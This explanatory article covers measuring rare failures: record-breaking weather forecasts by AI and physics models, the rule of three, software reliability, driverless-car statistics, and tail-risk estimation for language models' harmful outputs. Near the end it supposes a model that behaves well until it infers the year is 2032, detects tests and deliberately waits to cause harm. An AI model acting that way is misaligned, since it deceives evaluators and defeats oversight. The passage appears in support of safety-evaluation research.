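The threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at a chosen threshold, such as the local heat record, and lower scores are better. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate it with a record of 40 °C and a bell-curve forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature peaks at 43 °C, this forecast scores about 1.45. If the temperature stays below 40 °C, it scores about 0.60, however cool the day is, because it gave probability to a record that didn't occur. A forecast that ruled out a record would score 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.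 If these are the only two outcomes, the first forecast is better on average when more than 28 percent of such days peak at 43 °C.

Researchers usually report the result as skill, the percentage by which a model's average score improves on a reference model's. Negative skill means the model did worse than the reference.

### How much the deterministic forecasts reveal

GraphCast and HRES don't produce probabilities, which these scores require. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the same statistical procedure to every model's forecasts for 2020. It replaces each forecast with a probability distribution, based on which outcomes followed low forecasts and which followed high ones. The procedure assumes only that a higher forecast should get a higher distribution.

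This removes the reward for exaggeration. In the earlier example, the signal and the doubled signal rank the days in the same order, so the procedure gives them identical distributions and scores. A model that always understates heatwaves is not penalized either if its forecasts are higher on hotter days.

GraphCast beat HRES under this scoring on monthly records of temperature, wind, air pressure and precipitation at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. It was also generally ahead on temperature, wind and pressure when the forecasts were checked against ECMWF's analyses instead of ERA5. At individual locations, the differences were often too small to be sure of. For values above the historical 99th percentile, no model was significantly better than all the others in 93.5 percent of the combinations of place, variable and lead time.

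Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same 2020 data they used for scoring, so the results measure how much information a forecast contained, not how well anyone could have used it at the time. They also fitted the procedure to 2018 and 2019 data and applied it to 2020 for Pangu-Weather and HRES. The ranking of the two models mostly held at the 99th percentile, but the test could not distinguish them on records. The procedure gives probability only to values in the data it was fitted to, so it gave every new record a probability of zero for both models, and their scores were identical. A forecaster would need a further assumption about the tail of the distribution to give new records nonzero probabilities.

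Biegert and Zhang have since done a joint study, which Biegert and colleagues summarize. It compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, using the same analyses to start all four models and to check their forecasts. Scoring only the observed records favored HRES. With the threshold-weighted score, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently outperformed the AI models. Most of the AI models' penalty came from missed records, while most of HRES's came from false alarms.

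### Ensembles and record heat

AI models that produce ensembles don't need this conversion, because the share of ensemble members above a record is already a probability. Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google's ensemble models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022, and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both as issued and after a standard statistical correction. The historical limits again came from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, and they checked the forecasts against the HRES analysis.

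The first column below shows the improvement in Brier score over the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble for forecasts of heat records three days ahead. The second shows the share of records that were hotter than every member of the ensemble predicted, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. The third shows the ratio between how often records occurred and how often the three-day forecasts predicted them, so 1 is ideal.

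| Ensemble | Brier skill | Records above every member | Observed / predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| ECMWF, as issued | reference | 39–45% | 1.48 |

Both AI ensembles clearly did better than ECMWF's. They were also close to tail-calibrated for both the frequency and the size of extremes. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, but partly because it predicted records too often. The second column counts only days when a record occurred, so it favors forecasts that exaggerate. The Brier score also counts false alarms, and on that measure the corrected ensemble did much worse than the AI models.

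The choice of dataset also affected these results. The HRES analysis contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI models for records three days ahead, but a worse one at three and a half days. (Over most of the world's land, the three-day forecasts were for night and the three-and-a-half-day forecasts were for daytime.) The two AI models were trained partly on HRES analyses, and most of their deficit came from records that appear only in those analyses. An older version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, was trained on ERA5 alone. It beat the ECMWF ensemble when ERA5 was used as the truth and did worst when the HRES analysis was used.

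Neither dataset could settle the dispute, so Wessel and colleagues tested the models against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, each with its own historical record. WeatherNext 2 improved on the ECMWF ensemble's Brier score for records by 10 percent three days ahead and 19 percent at three and a half days. WeatherGen improved on it by 7 and 16 percent. This is probably the strongest evidence in the dispute, because none of the models had trained directly on the station data, although both reconstructions use them. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ECMWF's.

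### Deeper records, cold and wind

Some records are broken by only a fraction of a degree, which hardly tests extrapolation, so Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold in steps beyond the old record. They measured these steps in units of the normal year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extremes. They tested four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) on the weather of 2022. The reference was again ECMWF's ensemble, and forecasts were scored against ERA5 unless stated otherwise.

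At the old heat record, the AI models' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34 percent better than ECMWF's two days ahead, but only 2–10 percent better ten days ahead. For cold, the advantage fell from 34–41 percent to 9–17 percent over the same lead times. Two units beyond the old heat record, the two-day advantage rose to 55–62 percent. It should have shrunk if the AI models' forecasts were capped near the old record.

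The result for heat far beyond the record is weaker than it looks, because only 28 readings in ERA5 were that extreme and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about 8.3 times as often as it occurred, so the AI models' advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. Part of this overprediction may come from differences between ERA5, which was used to set the thresholds, and the climate of ECMWF's current model. Wessel and colleagues, who used the HRES analysis and counted all heat records, had found that the same ensemble predicted too few.

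On the 28 readings themselves, WeatherNext 2's full CRPS was 18 percent worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. This comparison has the opposite weakness, because it ignores false alarms and so favors an ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often. Even at the old record, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's two-day improvement on heat came from cases without a record. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't help much on the day a record falls. For cold, however, all four AI models also scored better on the records that occurred, at two units beyond the old record.

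The AI models' probabilities were often wrong for extreme heat. Two days ahead, U-Cast and GenCast-mini predicted the most extreme heat records more than twice as often as they occurred, and the other two models predicted them about two-thirds as often as they occurred. A model can score better than its rival and still give inaccurate probabilities.

The AI models were still weakest on wind. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat ECMWF's ensemble at every lead time and every margin above the old record. Two days ahead, three of the four models beat the ensemble by 16 to 19 percent at the old record, while GenCast-mini was 29 percent worse. Ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5 percent worse than the ensemble for the winds that exceeded the old record by the most. WeatherNext 2 predicted these winds 5.3 times as often as they occurred, and GenCast-mini 6.9 times. This overprediction is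 the opposite of what a cap on predicted extremes would cause.

Using the HRES analysis as the truth changed the rankings again. WeatherNext 2 did well on heat records, as expected of a model trained on such analyses. The other three models were generally worse than ECMWF's ensemble when the threshold was the old record, but most outperformed it at higher thresholds.

### What the dispute has settled

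The raw deterministic forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi contain too few records to be read as predictions of what will happen, especially many days ahead. It is much less certain that these models can't extrapolate, because a perfect forecast of the average would have similar faults, and the temperature rankings depend on the dataset. HRES's smaller errors on observed wind records still lack a full explanation.

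Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar difficulties, since they learn from the same data. In a May 2026 talk on *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang limited the conclusion to deterministic models and said the evaluation of ensembles was ongoing. The evidence now favors the AI ensembles over ECMWF's for heat records up to five days ahead, and weather station observations support this result. The evidence also favors the AI ensembles for cold, but without such an independent check, and it is mixed for wind. All of this evidence comes from one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

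Weather that breaks a local record may resemble earlier weather elsewhere, as Dubai's storm did. Even clearly outperforming other models on local records therefore would not prove that an AI model can predict weather unlike anything in its training data. The AI model failed to do so in the withheld-cyclone experiments, which tested this ability directly.

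## How much testing does a rare failure require?

The weather breaks enough records in a single year for researchers to compare forecasting models on them. But many failures are so rare that testers may never see one. Flight software can run for years without a fault, and a language model may answer the same question safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer. A test without failures is still informative, because a system that failed often would probably have failed during the test.

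### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p with 95 percent confidence, testers look for the value that would make a clean test only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

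p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above 1 percent at that confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

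The test is hard to pass, even for a good system. A system that fails once in 20,000 trials has half the failure rate that the 1-in-10,000 requirement allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need about 47,000 trials.

The trials also have to come from the conditions that matter. Suppose long agent tasks make up 1 percent of a language model's use. If testers run 30,000 trials sampled at random from all use and see no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But only about 300 of those trials were agent tasks, so the failure rate for agent tasks could still be as high as 1 percent. To show that this rate is also probably below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 3 million random trials, or 30,000 if they can sample agent tasks directly.

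A test can also provide less evidence when its trials are too similar or its checks miss failures. If testers make 100 slight variations on each of 300 situations, the 30,000 trials may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. If their checks catch only half of the failures, they need twice as many trials.

### Software that must almost never fail

Some safety-critical systems have had to meet a limit of one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the software. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 342 years.

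Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could avoid this problem. They considered reliability growth models, which track how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults and extrapolate the trend. These models also need far too much testing, because the rarest faults take the longest to appear.

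Another option is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that if one version fails, another can still work. Suppose two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 affects both versions, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, they fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failure rates are this low. Testers would have to observe how often both versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system.

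Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguished between building very reliable software and demonstrating that it is reliable. Engineers may well achieve one failure in a billion hours without being able to prove it. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in 2011 that the billion-hour requirement had prompted their paper. They showed how little a clean record proves by itself. If engineers start with no information about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure,

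chance of another s hours without a failure = t / (t + s).

Software that has run perfectly for a year therefore has only an even chance of running perfectly for another year.

Engineers usually do have some information at the start, such as the record of similar products or a mathematical proof about part of the code. This can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a program either has no serious fault or has one that makes it fail at least once in 10,000 runs. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule gives

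odds of a fault afterwards ≤ odds beforehand × (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If engineers start out thinking a fault is as likely as not, they need about 29,400 clean runs to be 95 percent sure there is none, almost the same as under the rule of three. If earlier evidence already makes them 90 percent sure, they need about 7,500. If it makes them 95 percent sure, they don't need to test at all, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier evidence.

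That evidence would have to be extremely strong for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and it is unclear where engineers could get it. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a less extreme target because they are compared with human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If nobody died, they would have to travel 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

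If anyone dies during testing, the cars must be driven many more miles. The figures below are all for 95 percent confidence. Those for showing an improvement also give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

| What the miles must show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, with no deaths in the test | 275 million |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion |
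| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion |
| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is 5% lower | 215 billion |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles is the distance needed to observe enough deaths for a precise estimate. The relative error of a count x is about 1/√x, so an estimate within 20 percent requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. If driverless cars had a death rate 80 percent below the human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they were safer.

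Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety by test driving them before release. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, has since collected much of its evidence in commercial service. It announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June.

Waymo's data page gives the exact total as 271.3 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But that figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for one. It does have enough data on injuries. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human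 drivers would have had about 58 on the same mileage.

Results for individual cities are less certain. In three cities, Waymo had no crashes causing serious injury or death. The table shows the rule of three applied to each city, with rates per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
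| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100 percent reduction. In Los Angeles, the upper limit on Waymo's crash rate is well below the human rate. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so the upper limit is above the human rate, and the lack of crashes doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars are safer there.

These miles provide little evidence about conditions in which the cars haven't driven. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far, and none of the cities gets appreciable snow. For driving in snow, n is close to zero, so the rule of three gives no useful limit. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo argues that its cars regularly meet difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping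 out from behind a parked car, and could not have such low crash rates if they handled them badly. This argument works well for hazards common in those cities, but it doesn't apply to snowstorms.

Crash rates may also differ between places in ways the overall figure doesn't show. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. Waymo's own data, however, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

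Waymo's figures also combine miles driven by many versions of its software. Strictly, the rule of three applies to a system that doesn't change, so the mile count would restart at zero with each new version. Waymo combines the miles because dividing them would leave too few for each version. Counting old miles is justified only if there is prior evidence that the new version is at least as safe.

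### Importance sampling

Testers can often manage with far fewer trials if they draw them from a source in which failures are common, then correct for the difference. This method is importance sampling. It uses the same kind of weights as the loan example, in which a bank gave more weight to old recession loans. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ w(x) h(x), where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x).

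Here p_use(x) is how often case x occurs in use, p_test(x) is how often the testers' source produces it, and h(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 500 ordinary trials, the expected number of failures is 0.05, and about 95 percent of such tests would find none. Now suppose testers have a source that fails 10 percent of the time, and that every failure is 1,000 times as common there as in ordinary use. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 trials, this source produces about 50 failures, and the estimate is

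50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. The number of failures varies by chance, so the estimate has a typical relative error of

√[(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 500)] ≈ 13 percent.

Ordinary sampling would take about 555,000 trials to reach the same precision.

This is an ideal case, because every failure has the same weight. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of failure, each occurring once in 20,000 ordinary trials. The testers' source produces the first kind in 10 percent of trials but the second only once in 100,000, so each failure of the second kind has a weight of 5. Most tests of 500 trials won't include one, and they will give about half the true failure rate, with a small apparent error. About one test in 200 will include one and give a rate roughly 100 times too high, which makes the average over many tests correct.

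If the source never produces the second kind of failure, the support condition for reweighting is not met and even the average is wrong. Testers therefore need to know something about how a system fails before they can choose a good source.

### Simulated traffic

Kalra and Paddock suggested accelerated testing and simulation to supplement road miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. A simulator that reproduces normal traffic spends nearly all its time on situations in which no crash could occur. Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous maneuvers when a crash was possible and to drive normally the rest of the time. They then weighted each crash by how likely those maneuvers were in normal traffic.

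The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating normal traffic. The researchers also tried it with a real automated car on test tracks, where the car reacted to simulated traffic. Liu and Feng argued in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the scarcity of dangerous moments is a problem for training driverless cars as well as for testing them.

The weights correct for the difference between dangerous and normal traffic in the simulator, but not for the difference between the simulator and a real road. If real drivers cut in front of other cars twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be about half the true rate. Running more simulations will reduce the random error in the estimate but won't correct this bias. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023)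 addresses this problem by training a simulator on recordings of real traffic and checking whether it reproduces the actual rates of crashes and near misses. That check is possible only where enough real crashes have happened to measure their rate.

Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These are good results, but the test included only crashes that humans had, so it can't show how often the software would crash where a human driver would not.

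### Rare answers from language models

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query safely many times and then give a harmful answer. The elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed query makes a model show a given behavior. Small probabilities matter because companies run these models on a large scale. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, and receives a million a day, will give one harmful answer a day on average.

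Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five fairly small models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 such requests, with no tricks to get around the refusals. For each request, they first generated one answer by always picking the most likely next word. They then generated 10,000 answers by drawing each word at random from the model's probabilities, as in normal use. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

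| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B with a few answers per request, but worse with 1,000.

Another program judged whether each answer was harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes could matter a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. In the Olmo test, the program flagged nothing for 82 percent of requests, which suggests that it wrongly flagged safe answers less often than that. But the program may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

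Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. For each model, they made an altered version that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted its answers by how likely the original model was to give them. They kept the altered version close enough to the original that it could still give any answer the original could, which satisfies the support condition.

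The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and it helped most when the fault was rare. The reduction in answers is far smaller than in the ideal example, at least partly because the weights vary from answer to answer.

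The comparison is less informative for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, even 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one failure on average, which is a poor basis for checking an estimate. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates, including one of about 5 in a trillion, are far too small for ordinary sampling to confirm.

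An accurate estimate for one query may also be a poor guide to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst result among new queries, which requires further assumptions about the tail.

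The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which companies often keep private. The tests covered single questions, not long conversations or agent tasks, and none of the models wrote out its reasoning before answering.

### Estimates from a model's internals

Angell and colleagues fixed the query and studied the range of answers. Testers may also want to know how often a bad output occurs over a range of inputs. Wu and Hilton (2025) call this problem low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They wanted to know whether they could use the numbers inside a model to estimate the probability of an output that nobody had yet seen it produce.

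Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating low probabilities on very small language models with one to four layers. They chose a word at random as the "catastrophe", then estimated how often random inputs would make the model choose it as the next word. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained that each method could use about as much computing power as 100,000 runs of the model, but the target probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true values, Wu and Hilton ran each model about a billion times, which would take far too much computing power for a large model.

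Their best method based on the model's internals splits the numbers the model computes just before choosing a word into two parts, A and B. It then combines every A with every B, including pairs from different inputs, so 100,000 runs give 10 billion combinations. The method counts how many of these would produce the target word, using a shortcut to avoid checking them one by one.

The method assumes that A and B are independent. It clearly outperformed ordinary sampling, which almost never found the target word, but two versions of importance sampling did better. The method used only the last stage of the model's calculations, so it was a weak test of what a deeper understanding of the model's internals could achieve.

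Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Its researchers still favor studying a model's internals because some failures may be too hard to trigger in tests. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies that reveal the test. Someone who could read the model's internals might find the rule without having to simulate 2032 convincingly.

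Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if the same inputs activate all 20, the probability is 1 percent. Butler and Finelli found a less extreme form of this problem with separately written programs.

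The center's researchers argue that the estimates don't need to be exact. A model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm should have a much higher probability of catastrophe than one that could cause it only by accident, so even a rough estimate might tell them apart. Nobody has yet shown this on a large model, and the group has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

### Why finding a failure doesn't give its rate

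AI developers often look for failures with red teams, people or programs that try to make a model misbehave. Finding an input that causes a failure proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens in use. A program that tries a million inputs, keeping and modifying the most promising ones, might find a failure that affects one user in ten or one that no user would ever trigger.

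Importance sampling also looks for failures where they are common, but unlike most searches, it records how likely each case is in ordinary use. Suppose a red team succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts. The 5 percent success rate applies to that team's attempts, and to convert it into a rate for ordinary users, testers would need to know how much more often the team produced each kind of input than users do.

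If a red team makes 30,000 independent attempts and none causes a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 for that team's success rate. Another team with a better method might succeed on its first attempt. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, testers need inputs that represent ordinary use, such as replayed user conversations.

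## Can rare behavior be forecast from milder observations?

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing failed during a test. Testers can often also measure how close each trial came to failing. A levee that held back a flood with an inch to spare is more worrying than one with ten feet to spare, although neither failed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, can use such near misses to make estimates about events larger than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate 100-year floods, and AI researchers have recently applied it to language models.

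### Why extremes follow a few patterns

The average of many independent measurements roughly follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how the single measurements vary. Maxima have a similar property. The highest flow in a century is also the highest of that century's ten-year maxima. If the distribution of maxima settles into a fixed shape as the periods get longer, the ten-year and hundred-year maxima must both have that shape, apart from their location and scale. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem shows that only three families of distributions, the Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull, keep their shape in this way.

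Keeping only the highest flow of each year wastes data, because one year may bring several great floods. Statisticians therefore often use every value above a high threshold, u. As u rises, the amount y by which values exceed it usually tends toward a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, determines how quickly larger values become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail, and each further step of the same size makes exceedances rarer by the same factor. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail. Far above the threshold, the excess then has to double, not just grow by another step, to become rarer by a given factor. With a negative ξ, the tail ends at σ/|ξ| above the threshold, and nothing larger can occur. The three cases correspond to Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull maxima.

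The T-year return level is the value that floods exceed once in T years on average. If floods pass the threshold λ times a year, they pass u + y at a yearly rate of λ × P(excess > y). Setting this rate equal to 1/T and solving for the level gives

return level = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(λT) when ξ is 0. The table applies the formula to an imaginary river that passes 100 cubic meters per second once a year on average, with σ = 30.

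| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 155 | 169 | 188 |
| 100 years | 190 | 238 | 327 |
| 10,000 years | 226 | 376 | 896 |

The estimates of the ten-year flood differ by about a fifth, and those of the 10,000-year flood by a factor of four. A record of ordinary length can't show which column is right. An estimate of ξ from k exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. A 74-year record of this river would contain about 74 exceedances, so if the true ξ were 0, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.23, which includes the values of ξ in all three columns.

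### What the theory requires

Milder observations can be used to forecast rare ones only if they all come from the same stable process. Suppose melting snow causes a river's floods in most years, but a summer storm causes a much larger one about once in two centuries. A curve fitted to 74 years of snowmelt floods describes only snowmelt floods, however well it fits. In Germany, adding older floods to the gauge record shortened the estimated return period of the July 2021 flood by a factor of ten thousand.

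The threshold must also be far enough into the tail for the formula to hold. Baggio and Muzy, in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), call this choice a notoriously difficult trade-off. A threshold that is too low violates the theory's assumptions, and one that is too high leaves too few values to estimate the tail.

The excesses of a bell curve, for example, approach an exponential tail (ξ = 0), but slowly. Of the values above two standard deviations, 5.9 percent also exceed three. Assuming that the same fraction would pass each additional standard deviation would overestimate the chance of exceeding five by a factor of about 17.

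### From a test set to the worst query in use

Testers can measure near misses unusually precisely in language models. A model may refuse a harmful query in every test, but testers can still estimate the query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities from a test of a few hundred queries to forecast the highest probability among many thousands.

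They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A p of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. Scores can take any value, but converting a score back always gives a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100 percent.

They then rank the test queries by score and estimate how rare each of the ten highest scores is. The highest of 1,000 counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, the next highest as 2 in 1,000, and so on. If the scores have an exponential tail, the logarithm of S, the share of queries above a given score, falls in a straight line:

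log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Ordinary least squares gives the slope a, which is negative, and the intercept b. To extend the line, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this rearranges to

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print the formula with log n − b instead, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a follow-up study, has the plus sign. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

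Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is −1.41 and p is about 1.7 percent. (With the printed sign, the answer would be 99.6 percent.)

If we write p as 10 to the power of −k, then on a straight line every tenfold increase in queries multiplies k by the same factor, here 4/6.

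| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Small changes in the test results can change the forecast considerably. If the worst query in 1,000 had a p of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 percent. If p were 1 in 3,200, the forecast would rise to 6.4 percent. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

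Using a straight line means assuming that ξ is 0 on the scale of the scores, which extreme value theory allows but doesn't require. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with the training of language models, in which the logarithm of the average error tends to fall steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They reason that picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of search, so its result might improve in the same regular way. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but the main support for using one has to come from the tests.

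### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries from one set of instructions. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test set and forecast the results for 10,000 or more.

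For comparison, the log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the test scores, from typical queries as well as the worst ones, and extends that curve. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
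| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was more accurate than the bell curve for all three quantities. It underestimated the worst query's probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

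An average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Yet 72 percent of the forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is usually fairly close and sometimes wildly wrong, and it gives no interval to show which. (In absolute terms the errors were small, under 2 percentage points on average, because most of the probabilities were tiny.)

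Adding test queries improved the straight line's forecasts much more than the bell curve's. When the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, the average error on the worst query fell from 2.0 to 1.3 for the line, but only from 2.4 to 2.3 for the bell curve. With 900 test queries and 90,000 queries in use, 86 percent of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. Larger test sets contain more extreme scores, so their ten highest scores are more likely to fall in the range where the straight line holds.

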